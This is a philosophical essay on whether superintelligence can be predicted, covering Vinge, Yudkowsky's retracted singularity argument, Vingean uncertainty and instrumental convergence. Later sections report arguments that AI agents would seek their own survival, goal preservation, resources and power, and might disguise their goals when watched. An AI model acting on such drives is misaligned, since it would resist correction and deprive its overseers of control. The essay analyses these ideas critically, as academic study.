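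Other accounts sound apocalyptic. In *The AI Revolution*, a popular essay subtitled *Our Immortality or Extinction*, Urban (2015) writes that superintelligence will be either "a dream or a nightmare for us", which rules out everything in between. Vinge had already imagined an outcome in between in 1998, when he suggested that superhuman minds might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, where data rates could be higher. That might leave the Earth largely to us, though he worried that some second- and third-rate superhumans might stay behind. The activities of the minds that left could be completely obscure to us, and life on Earth might be merely tolerable.

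The philosopher Max More complained in the same exchange that the idea combined technological excitement with "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes". Discussion of the singularity often does have that tone, but people who expect a religious apocalypse claim to know the outcome, which is unknown under the unpredictability definition.

The young Yudkowsky went further than any of these writers, holding that the singularity was both incomprehensible and good. In *Sites*, an announcement of his new web pages, Yudkowsky (1996) promised to drive home the "utter incomprehensibility" of beings smarter than humans and to explain why it was futile to discuss life after the singularity. He also offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" This combination is odd, because if nobody can say anything about life after the singularity, it isn't obvious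 why anyone should hurry to reach it.

In his contribution to the 1998 exchange, Yudkowsky admitted that he could not work out what the ultimate good was. But he argued that minds after the singularity would be smarter, so they would be better at working it out, more likely to be influenced by it and better able to bring it about. If such minds exterminated you, he wrote, their reasons would be so compelling that a suitably upgraded version of you would agree and "helpfully commit suicide". He acknowledged that the argument assumed that moral questions have true answers, and that if morality was arbitrary, he could be "suicidally wrong".

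The argument allows for a great deal of unpredictability, because someone can expect a wise mind to do the right thing without knowing what that is. But it conflicts with the strong claim, because "they will do what is right" is itself an extremely useful prediction. Its weakest step is the assumption that a mind that knows what is good will be moved by it. Plenty of people know what they ought to do and don't do it. Bostrom rejected this step in the same exchange, calling it a mistake to think that any sufficiently intelligent being will "revolt" and take up a worthy goal. He gave park benches as an example of what it might pursue instead.

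Yudkowsky later retracted the argument. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he reconstructs a 1997 version that was meant to be inescapable. He argued that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero. That possibility therefore adds nothing to the expected value of any choice (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), so we may ignore it and act as if life has a meaning. People have failed to discover that meaning, so they should build a superintelligence to find it. The young Yudkowsky answered the objection that the machine would wipe us out by saying that either this would be right, or nothing is right and building the machine is no worse than anything else.

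The argument is right that we can ignore the possibility that life is meaningless when choosing between options. If there is a 40% chance that all outcomes are worth zero, that chance adds zero to every option and doesn't change which is best. Yudkowsky points out that the same would be true if all outcomes were worth 100, since every option would then gain 40.

But the reply to the objector leaves out the possibility that the machine wipes us out even though doing so is wrong. Suppose that, within the remaining 60%, the machine is equally likely to do what is right, worth 100, or to destroy everything, worth −1,000. With these illustrative numbers, the expected value of building it is 0.3 × 100 − 0.3 × 1,000, or −270, compared with zero for leaving things as they are. Yudkowsky explains that he missed this case because he assumed, without noticing, that a logic able to compel any mind to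 act must be what people mean by "right".

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky describes how he gave up that assumption. He was trying to write a science fiction story about a physical effect that forced events towards certain outcomes without any thought. This led him to the idea of an optimization process, which "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". An intelligent machine does this with a model of which actions lead to which outcomes and a ranking of those outcomes. If the ranking changes, the machine will use the same model to steer the world somewhere else, just as the chess program can switch sides without playing any worse.

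Yudkowsky then saw that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. On his website, he now calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". The retraction removes his reason for thinking that greater intelligence would make the outcome good. It doesn't show that the singularity must be bad, because a machine with a better ranking would do something better.

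Vinge had been wary of the argument from the start, although he wanted to believe it. In 1998 he wrote that he felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comments, and that this should make him very careful. He noted that Yudkowsky presented the singularity as both good and practically inevitable, a combination he said had driven many of the most successful ideologies, whether or not their claims were true.

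The claims that the singularity is inevitable and that it will be good do not support each other. Ageing, for example, has been inevitable so far, but few people think it is good. The two claims persuade people when combined because anyone who doubts that the change is good hears that resistance is pointless, and anyone who feels powerless is reassured that things will turn out well. Vinge believed something close to the claim of inevitability. In his 1993 paper, he argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation gives such an advantage that a ban would only let someone else get there first. He did not infer that it would be good. He also allowed that the combined claim is sometimes true, so he advised watching what happens and comparing it with the scenarios.

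### Lost foresight as a harm

Someone could still object that the definition is not neutral, because losing the ability to foresee the future is itself a harm. Many common definitions add a loss of control, which seems worse. For example, the Newsweek article *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) describes the singularity as the point where AI advances so rapidly that it "transcends human control and comprehension".

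Sanders reports that Altman said on a podcast of 6 December 2026 that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity", though in July he had said that we were already in it. Altman thinks governments will have to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, because he wants people to still understand the future and be able to "make good predictions" about it. He added that things we can't understand may also be harder to control. He called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" who found this conclusion hard to accept, so he would apparently give up some progress to keep the future predictable.

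Losing foresight can make outcomes worse. For example, a farmer might live where wet and dry years are equally common. Wheat yields 12 tonnes in a wet year and 2 in a dry one, and millet yields 6 in either. With a reliable forecast, the farmer plants wheat before wet years and millet before dry ones, and averages 9 tonnes a year. Without a forecast, the best choice is wheat every year, which averages 7 tonnes, or 2 tonnes less.

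Losing the forecasts doesn't determine whether the farmer ends up better or worse off. Suppose better seed arrives in the year the forecasts stop and adds 5 tonnes to every yield. The farmer then averages 12 tonnes, up from 9. If a crop disease arrives instead and takes a tonne off every yield, the average falls to 6. With forecasts, the averages would have been 14 and 8, so the farmer loses 2 tonnes in both cases.

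The farmer wants forecasts only for the sake of the harvest. Some people may also value foresight for its own sake, because they think a good life includes planning and steering one's own future. Vinge seems to have felt something like this. After describing a universe of benevolent gods in which people get every safe wish, he added that he might wish to become one of the gods. If he was right to want that, even the most benign singularity would involve a loss for those who remained as they were.

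This is a fair point, and the definition does mention something many people have reason to regret. But one regrettable feature doesn't determine whether the whole event is good or bad. A patient under general anaesthetic gives up all awareness and control for several hours, which hardly anyone would do for no reason, but that doesn't settle whether the operation was worth having. In the same podcast, Altman predicted that AI would find a cure for the common cold. People with colds would have little reason to refuse the cure just because nobody had foreseen how the AI would find it.

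A loss of control is more serious than a loss of predictability, because people who have control can correct mistakes, including mistakes about what to expect. The unpredictability definition doesn't include loss of control, and even people who add it need a further premise to conclude that the singularity would be good or bad. Someone who hands their affairs to an honest and capable trustee gives up control and may be much better off, but with a dishonest trustee they may lose everything and have no way to get it back. The better comparison depends on what the more capable minds want and how they treat people. Altman evidently has doubts about that too, since he said his confidence that nothing would go wrong for people after "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human input) was "not super-high".

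## The argument that a lesser mind cannot predict a greater one

Vinge's comparisons with dogs and flatworms suggest that lesser minds cannot foresee what greater ones will do, but they don't explain why. A short argument offers an explanation, and it is easiest to follow in chess because people largely agree on what it means to be a better player.

1. If you could predict every move that a better player would make in your place, you could make those moves yourself.
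2. If you made those moves, you would play as well as the better player.
3. You do not play as well as the better player.
4. Therefore, you cannot predict every move that the better player would make.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to find a false premise. The words "in your place" matter because a spectator might guess every move of a one-sided game, where there is usually only one sensible reply, without being able to play as well as a champion. To play that well, you would need to predict what the champion would do in whatever positions your own games reach.

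The general version of the argument appears in *Vinge's Principle* on Arbital, a website explaining mathematics and AI to which Yudkowsky contributed. According to the article, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. Anyone who writes a superhuman chess program therefore cannot predict its moves "without machine aid". MIRI's *New report* (2015) announces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares that applies the principle to a machine that designs its own successor. The machine has to decide whether to build the successor without knowing in detail what the successor will do, because a machine that knew this would already be as smart as its successor.

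In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turns the argument into a proof about superintelligence. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" a system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its ultimate goals. He then supposes that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

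Under this definition, a system can be unpredictable even if we can predict most of what it does. Suppose you have a 90% chance of guessing each move of a chess program correctly. Your chance of getting 40 moves in a row right is only about 1.5%, so you can't predict the program consistently. Yampolskiy notes that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible. A typical chess position has roughly 30 legal moves, so random guesses are right about 3% of the time. Someone who gets 12 moves out of 40 right does about nine times better than that, which is consistent with the proof.

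### Copies, programs and extra time

You can sometimes predict what a better player will do without being able to do it yourself. A tennis fan may know that the champion is about to serve wide but be unable to hit that serve. You might predict that a superintelligence will buy a certain mine but not have the money to buy it yourself. The argument therefore works only when the hard part is deciding what to do. This is true of chess, where anyone can move the pieces, and of much invention and planning.

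Even then, people can sometimes predict a player without having the player's skill. In a 1948 report, Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a person who works through a program's instructions with pencil and paper. In a passage that Proudfoot quotes in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, the operator of such a machine plays chess against a rather poor player, who may find it difficult to tell whether the moves come from the instructions or from another person. Someone with a second copy of the instructions could work out each move in advance, however badly they played.

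A reader's comment on the Arbital page raises the same objection about Deep Blue. We could in principle work through its program by hand, so perhaps it is only faster than we are. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person examining one position a minute without stopping would need about 380 years to get through one second of its search, and more than 68,000 years for a move on which it spent three minutes.

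Whether someone with the program on paper is as good as Deep Blue therefore depends on whether the game is timed. The person could follow the program to play exactly as Deep Blue does in an untimed game, but would run out of time before their first move in a timed one. Sullivan's objection about emulating a computer by hand had the same weakness. The argument still holds if it is limited to predictions made in the time available.

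Arbital's *Vinge's Law* lists some other advantages that novelists have when they write about characters smarter than themselves. A novelist can plant the materials for a solution in earlier chapters, pick only puzzles that the character can solve, and make a plan succeed even if it only sounds brilliant. A forecaster can do none of this, because forecasters don't control which problems come up or which plans work.

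It is also debatable whether making the same decisions as a superintelligence would make you as smart as one. Proudfoot mentions the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which converses like an intelligent being by looking up its replies in a vast table. Many people would deny that it is intelligent. Turing's remarks suggest the reply that nobody could build such a machine, and that it would take years to answer if they did. That is a good practical reply, but it doesn't establish Yampolskiy's assumption that equal decisions require equal intelligence. His proof is easier to defend if it concerns performance. A person who could predict all of a superintelligence's decisions would perform as well as it does, but by assumption no person can perform that well with the time and tools that people have.

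Better tools could change this. The quickest way to predict a chess program exactly is to run a second copy on an equally fast computer, with the same settings and the same random numbers if it uses any. But a copy of a superintelligence is another superintelligence, so forecasting this way requires first building the thing whose effects one wants to foresee. In an essay on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point about control. They cite the good regulator theorem, which they take to mean that whatever controls a system must have the same structure as that system. A controller for a superintelligence might then need predicting just as much as the superintelligence itself. This seems too strong for control in general, since a thermostat controls a room's temperature without being much like the room. But they are probably right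 about exact prediction of every action.

A person could also read the program and find a shortcut, such as a rule that it always opens with the same pawn. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) gives a game theory result about how useful such knowledge could be. It assumes that a person has access to an AI's strategy and responds to it rationally, and that the AI cannot predict precisely what the person will choose. On those assumptions, the AI cannot outperform the person in every game. Without access to the strategy, the person has to rely on beliefs about it that may be wrong, and the result no longer holds.

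The workings of current AI systems are difficult to access. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes these systems as mostly "an enormous set of inscrutable numbers" that nobody can read as instructions. Their developers can have every number on a disk and still need to run the system to find out what it will do.

### Recognising a good move

People can often recognise a good choice that they would not have found. For example, it takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but only a moment to check that 83 × 97 works. If you can recognise what a better player would choose, perhaps you can predict it without playing as well.

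In chess, someone who could always recognise the best move on seeing it could play perfectly by considering each of the 30 or so legal moves in turn. Since nobody plays perfectly, nobody reliably recognises the best move either. In other domains, such as mathematics, people may be good at checking an answer, but there are far too many possible answers to go through. They can predict a greater mind's choice only if somebody gives them a shortlist that contains it.

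*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested how well four grandmasters could find the moves of AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself to play chess far better than any human. The researchers chose puzzles illustrating ideas in the program's play that seemed new to human players. At first, the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move in 0% to 38% of the puzzles. After seeing its lines of play, they did so in 42% to 58%. Some had named AlphaZero's move as a possibility but decided against it.

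The study was small and the positions were unusual, so these figures don't show how often grandmasters would match AlphaZero in an ordinary game. But people can evidently get better at anticipating a stronger player. This is compatible with the argument, because the grandmasters presumably improved by learning something about chess, and even the best of them missed more than 40% of the moves.

### Groups

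A group may be able to predict what none of its members can. In 2025, some 143,000 people voted on moves in a game against Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked chess player, and drew after six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). Hardly any of them could have expected a draw playing alone.

Crowds don't always do so well. LatestLY reports that Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people in 1999, and that Viswanathan Anand beat nearly 70,000 in 2024. The crowd that played Carlsen also had advisers, according to The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves*, so the draw may owe as much to a few experts as to the vote. And because the members were choosing their own moves, they could have drawn the game without predicting most of Carlsen's.

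The argument applies to groups as well as individuals. If a group could predict every move that a player would make in its place, the group would play as well as that player. So the argument rules out such prediction only if the player is better than the group, not just better than each member. This is a problem for Yampolskiy's proof, which defines superintelligence as a system smarter than any person. A superintelligence that meets this definition might still be predictable to a large research institute, or to humanity as a whole. To exclude this, the proof would need to define superintelligence as also smarter than any group of people working together.

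### Simple and rich domains

The argument fails in noughts and crosses because no player can be better than a competent person. The nine squares can fill in at most 362,880 orders, and many of those are mirror images or rotations of one another. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies.

You may still be unable to predict a perfect player's moves. All nine opening moves in noughts and crosses lead to a draw if both sides then play well, so a perfect player could choose any of them. The argument's failure only removes one reason for thinking the player is unpredictable, and doesn't prove that the player is predictable.

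The argument fails only if you know the best play yourself. In 2007 researchers used computers to prove that draughts is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and their program can play it perfectly. Nobody can memorise that much analysis, so a person who plays the program without a computer's help still faces a better player.

Writers on this subject call the more complicated domains "rich". According to Alignment Forum's *rich domain*, a domain is rich, relative to your intelligence, to the extent that it has too many strategies, with too little pattern to them, for you to find all the best ones, and you can't easily rule out particular events or achievements from what you know about how it works. On this definition, noughts and crosses may be fairly rich for a four-year-old.

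Abstract chess has far too many strategies for anyone to search, but we know from the rules exactly what cannot happen. For example, a bishop that starts on a white square can never reach a black one. LessWrong's *logical game* therefore does not count abstract chess as a rich domain, and contrasts it with chess in the real world, where someone might rearrange the board when the opponent isn't looking. But nobody could predict Deep Blue's moves even within the rules. So the argument needs only the first of the two conditions, that you cannot find all the best strategies.

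The second condition matters outside formal games. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a real game of chess that are not chess moves, including bribing the referees, drugging the opponent and sabotaging the cameras to make the opponent look like a cheat. Someone who had completely mastered the abstract game might foresee none of these. Most things in the real world affect many others, so nearly every practical problem has solutions missing from a list of the obvious moves.

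### What the argument establishes

People cannot predict every action of a more capable agent in a rich domain exactly, in time and without help. Engineers therefore cannot check the safety of a superintelligence by writing down beforehand everything it will do.

The argument falls far short of showing that a greater mind is wholly unpredictable, because you can be unable to predict all of somebody's actions and still predict many of them. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) cites a version of Yampolskiy's paper whose longer title limits the impossibility to "Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent". Yampolskiy himself concludes that "we are able to make some predictions about AIs we design".

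The argument doesn't establish the strong claim, because useful predictions about a world don't always require predicting the individual actions that shape it. Weather is similar, in that people in Norway can know in June that they will need a winter coat without knowing whether it will rain on 14 January. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how people may also be confident of the result a smarter agent will bring about while being unsure of its actions.

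The argument also applies to human progress. Anyone who could have predicted in 1904 exactly what Einstein would publish on relativity in 1905 would have had the theory first. People have always lived with minds better than their own at something, and have been unable to predict what those minds would come up with. Superintelligence would be new in surpassing everyone in nearly every field. That gives some support to the weak claim, since people could foresee less and no human expert could tell them what to expect. But the difference is one of degree, and we can't tell from the argument how large it would be.

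### Cognitive uncontainability

Predicting an agent's next action is different from knowing what it could do. Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds and cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. A novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, so the program is uncontainable in chess. It is still easily containable in the room, because the novice knows it won't reach out and knock the board over.

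Greater intelligence can make an agent uncontainable, but an agent less capable than we are can be uncontainable too, because it may search among possibilities that people have trouble thinking of. The Alignment Forum page refers to an old experiment with an evolutionary algorithm, a program that varies designs at random and keeps those that score best. The program was supposed to produce a clock circuit, and it did so by using transistors to form a radio, although it did not understand radio or anything else.

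A stronger player can also struggle to predict a weaker one. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports a test of existing chess programs, including an open-source version of AlphaZero, on games between people. The programs did not predict the human moves well, but a version called Maia, which the researchers trained on human games, was much more accurate. The original programs could find better moves than the players did, but that ability is little help in predicting a player's mistakes. People may likewise fail to predict an AI system because they have too little experience of how it goes wrong.

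Being unable to predict what a system will do doesn't mean that it is smarter than we are. Aguirre calls AI systems "inherently unpredictable" because they learn how to achieve goals without explicit instructions. That may be true of a system with no superhuman abilities, so this kind of unpredictability is not in itself a sign of a singularity.

In a more extreme kind of uncontainability, we could not recognise a good strategy even if we saw it. LessWrong calls this *strong uncontainability* and gives the example of asking someone in the tenth century how people a thousand years later might cool a house. They could suggest diverting a stream through the living room, but not an air conditioner. Even if they happened to imagine the exact blueprint, they would have no reason to expect it to work without first learning how pressure affects temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

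People in the tenth century had brains like ours but did not know many of the physical laws we use today. It would be surprising if we were the first generation to have found all the laws that matter, which is a fairly good reason to think that a superintelligence would have options we cannot list. But the people who later built things using those laws did not need greater intelligence, since they mainly had more accumulated knowledge. There are also limits to what we should expect a superintelligence to do. One example, from LessWrong, is turning lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals, which we have good reason to think no agent can do, however smart. We can rule that out without listing everything the agent could do instead.

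### Whether greater intelligence makes an agent less predictable

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect a general trade-off between intelligence and predictability. An intelligent system is good at making predictions, and the better its methods become, the harder it is for others to keep up. They add that if a less intelligent system can easily predict what another system will do, the second system is arguably not so intelligent.

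That last remark makes the trade-off depend partly on how people use the word "intelligent". Turing noticed this in 1948, when he wrote, in the passage Proudfoot quotes, that if we can explain and predict something's behaviour, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". One person might consider a machine intelligent while another, who had found out its rules, would not. But the machine would play chess equally well in both cases. If intelligence means the ability to solve problems, a machine can be intelligent and still be predictable to someone who knows enough about it.

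Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give a more careful argument that no simple procedure can predict with certainty whether a highly intelligent system's behaviour will stay within acceptable bounds. They assume that no intelligent system can be certain of the result of its own deliberation beforehand, because the result depends on weighing the reasons. If a simple procedure could predict the result, the system could run that procedure on itself and know the result in advance, which contradicts the assumption.

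They accept that an outside observer with complete knowledge of someone's brain might predict that person's decision, but think this would take far more computation than the decision itself. They also concede that the argument does not work against predictions that are merely probable, noting that you can be fairly confident you won't have ice cream for dinner without thinking about it in detail. Since most useful forecasts are only probable, this concession means the argument does not support the strong claim.

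The argument is also weak as a case against certainty. One feature of a result may be easy to know even when the full result cannot be known without going through the long process that produces it. To find 4,817 × 6,392 you have to do the multiplication, but you can tell immediately that the answer ends in 4, because 7 × 2 = 14. Similarly, a system might be unable to predict its exact decision but still be certain that the decision will stay within acceptable bounds. Nobody knows how to design a superintelligence whose safety is as easy to check as a last digit, but that is an engineering problem, and nothing in the nature of deliberation shows that it cannot be solved.

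Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a predictor's surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. He proposes measuring surprise by how much an observation changes the predictor's beliefs. The rule can't hold for very large differences, because someone who already does no better than chance at guessing one program's moves will find a much stronger program hardly any harder to guess.

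A weaker chess player can predict a stronger one's move in some positions. If you can see a checkmate in one move, you can be almost certain that a grandmaster will play it, while a beginner might miss it. Greater skill makes a player more predictable when you know the best move, and usually less predictable when you don't. How predictable a superintelligence would be therefore depends on how often people can work out which action would best serve its goals.

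## Predicting the result without predicting the steps

A weaker player can't predict every move of a chess champion, but almost anybody can predict that the champion will beat a beginner. Yudkowsky takes this as a clue to what people mean when they call somebody intelligent. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he imagines Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell their skill levels apart. He can only guess either player's next move by looking for the best move he can find himself, so he would make the same guess for both in any given position. His belief that Kasparov is the better player changes only his prediction of the outcome, by leading him to put more probability on final positions that are wins for Kasparov.

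The same essay describes a friend driving a passenger to the airport in an unfamiliar city. At each junction, the passenger has no idea whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on, but is confident of reaching the airport. The passenger would be just as confident if the friend lived across town and took completely different turns. With most predictions, if you can predict the result, you can also predict the steps. For example, if a coin starts heads up and somebody turns it over every minute, you can work out that it will show heads after a hundred minutes, and you can work out its face after 37 minutes the same way.

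### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

In Arbital's version of the chess example, you are playing Deep Blue, which has 20 legal moves. You have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5%. Deep Blue will play exactly one of the 20, so your estimates are calibrated, meaning that things you call 5% likely happen about 5% of the time. You are still nearly certain to lose, and might put Deep Blue's chance of winning at 99.9%.

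You can measure the difference in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The formula, H = −Σ p log₂ p, multiplies each possibility's probability by its base-2 logarithm, adds the results and changes the sign. For 20 equally likely moves, it gives log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. A result with probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1% gives about 0.011 bits, so you are nearly 400 times as uncertain about one move as about the outcome of the game.

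Suppose a program called RandomBlue takes Deep Blue's place. On each turn, it picks a move at random, using the probabilities you would have assigned to Deep Blue's moves. Your predictions for the next move are exactly the same as before, but you will probably beat RandomBlue because it chooses its moves at random.

Yudkowsky's original example, in his post *Expected Creative Surprises* (24 October 2008), was about Kasparov. The random player drew its moves from Yudkowsky's own guesses about what Kasparov would play, and he named it RYK, for "Randomized Yudkowsky-Kasparov". Yudkowsky knows some chess, so his guesses would favour sensible moves, and RYK would play better than a program that chose any legal move. It would still be no match for Kasparov, because it would sometimes make a dreadful move that Kasparov would avoid. Even careful guesses would include such moves, because a weak player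 can't reliably tell a dreadful move from a brilliant one and has to leave some probability on both. If RYK has even a 5% chance of blundering on each turn, it has an 87% chance of blundering at least once in 40 moves.

Your beliefs about a player's moves don't settle your beliefs about the result. Suppose a position has only two legal moves, one winning and one losing, and you can't tell which is which. You think Deep Blue is equally likely to play either, but if you are sure that it can tell them apart, you are also sure that it will win. RandomBlue, which picks at random, has the same 50% chance of playing each move, but only a 50% chance of winning. If a game required ten such choices, RandomBlue would win one game in 1,024 on average. Your probabilities for the moves don't include your belief that Deep Blue's choice depends on which move is good.

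Arbital attributes the gap to our lack of "logical omniscience", the ability to work out everything that follows from what we know. The rules of chess determine which of the two moves wins. If you could work it out, you would give that move a probability of 100%, and RandomBlue would play it every time. The better you are at chess, the smaller the difference between the two programs.

Suppose you are playing chess and think there is a 90% chance that move A wins for your opponent and a 10% chance that move B does. If your opponent is Deep Blue, you trust its play completely, and it plays B, you should conclude that B wins, which is bad news for you. If RandomBlue plays B, you have learned nothing about the position, and the good news for you is that there is still a 90% chance it missed the winning move. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between the "creative unpredictability" of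 intelligence and the "noisy unpredictability" of a random number generator. How you should interpret a surprising move depends on how much you trust the player. A strange move by a strong but erratic opponent could be either inspired or a mistake.

Vingean uncertainty is Arbital's term for being unsure what a smarter agent will do while being confident of the result it will bring about. The name fits Vinge's more extreme statements imperfectly, since Arbital explicitly rejects the idea that we can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves. As a game-playing program gets stronger, people become worse at guessing its moves but surer that it will win. An EA Forum post, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, describes some of AlphaZero's moves as beyond the comprehension of the smartest humans. Its author would still bet a life's savings that AlphaZero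 would win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, working together on one move a day, won a single one.

### What the inference needs

The passenger in the car must know that the friend wants to get to the airport in time for the flight, and must believe that the friend knows the city and can plan a route. The passenger also needs a description of the outcome that doesn't depend on the steps, such as "we arrive at the airport." A prediction about a superintelligence would need the same things.

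In chess, the information needed to predict the result is easy to get. Deep Blue's programmers built it to search for winning positions, so they knew its goal without knowing its moves. The rules define a win exactly, and past games show how strong the program is. The prediction also depends on how strong the opponent is. Deep Blue would certainly beat you, but in its 1997 match against Kasparov it won two games, lost one and drew three, and nobody could have been 99.9% sure of the result of any game.

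The first superintelligence would have no such record. People could be confident that it was better than they were at nearly everything, but some goals are too hard for anyone. If it tried to send a message faster than light, the safest prediction would be failure. For many other goals, people wouldn't know whether success was possible.

Many goals are also much harder to describe than a win at chess. Yampolskiy points out that people may know a system's goal only in abstract terms, such as making the world better. Someone who knows only this has very little idea what the world will look like afterwards. One engineer might predict a world without disease and another a world without cars, and both would say their prediction followed from the goal.

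Even an exact goal determines only part of the outcome. If you know only that a friend is driving to the airport, you can't predict whether the car will take a toll road, break the speed limit or wake a baby on the way. Yampolskiy argues that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and that most of them have harmful side effects. If a superintelligence's only goal is to prove a theorem, you might be very confident that it will succeed but have no idea what will happen to the city where the computer is. The people who live there would reasonably call their future unpredictable.

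Large-scale results are sometimes predictable even in systems that have no goals. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Some of these are "computationally irreducible", meaning that there is no quicker way to find their exact state than to run them step by step. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that coarser versions of some of them could still reproduce their large-scale behaviour without tracking the small-scale details. So a system's broad behaviour may be predictable even when there is no shortcut to its details. But someone first has to find a coarser description that works, and nobody has one for a world run by superintelligences.

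### When the goal is unknown

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, suggests three ways to predict the motivation of a superintelligence whose goals are unknown. If its designers can give it the goal they intend, knowing about them helps you predict that goal. If it began as a copy of a human brain, it may have inherited that person's motives, though copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. If you know nothing about its designers or origin, you can still ask what would be useful to almost any agent, whatever its goals.

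Watching the agent may also help you predict the result. Arbital notes that if the results of its past actions have a short description, that description may be its goal, and you can expect similar results in future. For example, a neighbour whose journeys always end at the hospital by eight probably works there. This inference is much less reliable if the agent knows somebody is watching and benefits from giving a false impression.

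Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals call for many of the same means. Bostrom credits Stephen Omohundro with two pioneering papers on it. Bostrom's human example is tax returns, which most people don't want to file for their own sake, but not filing causes trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want. You can therefore predict that a stranger will file a tax return without knowing the stranger's goals.

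Bostrom lists five things that many superintelligent agents would have reason to seek: their own survival, the preservation of their final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. A machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi can calculate more of them if it still exists tomorrow, still has that goal and has more computers. Even a modest goal may lead a machine to use a lot of resources. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could finish them and then use more resources to check repeatedly that there were 32. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the machine would continue if checking had no drawbacks and it had no better use for the resources.

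The same idea allows people to recognise intelligence without knowing its goals. Arbital gives the example of finding an enormous alien machine. If it contained pipes made of hard metal that keeps its shape and superconducting cables that carry power without waste, you could guess that a capable designer built it, even without knowing what the machine did. You would know more about the aliens' methods than about their goals, which is the reverse of the Deep Blue case.

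Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests the idea more formally. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals by treating them as random, so that every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. Suppose there are three possible outcomes and the agent has to go through one of two doors. The first door leads only to A, and the second leads to a choice between B and C. The agent will take the second door two times out of three, because that is how often its favourite will be B or C. If there are 100 outcomes and one door gives a choice of 99 of them, the agent will take that door 99% of the time.

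This supports the idea that agents tend to choose the options that give them more power, meaning more control over what happens later. But if one door leads to a choice between A and B and the other to a choice between C and D, neither gives more power, and a forecaster who knows nothing about the agent's goals can do no better than chance. Tarsney proves that some options will always be impossible to rank by power. He concludes that the idea is at least partly true but may be of limited use for prediction, except when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, as a superintelligence might.

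Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected value as measured by its own goals. He calls this a substantive assumption and is sceptical of arguments that any sufficiently capable agent must behave that way. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* similarly argues that convergence depends on how a system turns its goals into plans. For example, a system that plans by working out what a conscientious employee would do might never consider taking over a power station, even if the electricity would help a lot. So you need to know something about how a mind works to predict what it will seek, even if you don't need to know its goals.

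Some of the individual items are also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, published in Philosophical Studies, argues that a rational agent has no need to preserve its goals. Bostrom had already listed cases in which an agent would have a reason to change them, for example to win the trust of a trading partner who could inspect its mind. If goals can change, a prediction based on today's goal may fail a century from now. Tarsney reports that another philosopher, Gallow, accepts that some means are convergent but doesn't think that power is among them.

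Much of this debate is about danger. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that none of the leading defences of the instrumental convergence thesis establishes it in a strong enough form to support the fear that AI systems will seize power from humanity. A forecast can rely on a weaker form, since even a tendency is informative. But a tendency may be too weak to tell people what they most want to know, because it may show what an agent will seek without showing how hard it will try to get it. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) discusses the objection that AI systems might want power, but not enough to cause human extinction to get it. The comparison is with countries, which nearly all want power but seldom try to destroy all their rivals.

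Bostrom thinks we can predict that a superintelligence would seek resources and use them for its final goals, but not how it would pursue them. It could use methods that nobody had thought of, perhaps based on physics that nobody has discovered. This is another case of Vingean uncertainty, except that the prediction relies on a means that is useful for many goals rather than on a known goal.

### An expanding sphere

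Bostrom's most specific forecast from this reasoning is that a superintelligence would colonise space, spreading in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He made it in 1998, in comments that Yampolskiy quotes. His 2012 paper explains that a superintelligence with advanced technology could build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that makes copies of itself from the material it finds. The superintelligence would then need only one successful probe to reach a large part of the observable universe. The gains would be huge, because doubling the radius of the colonised sphere would multiply its volume by eight.

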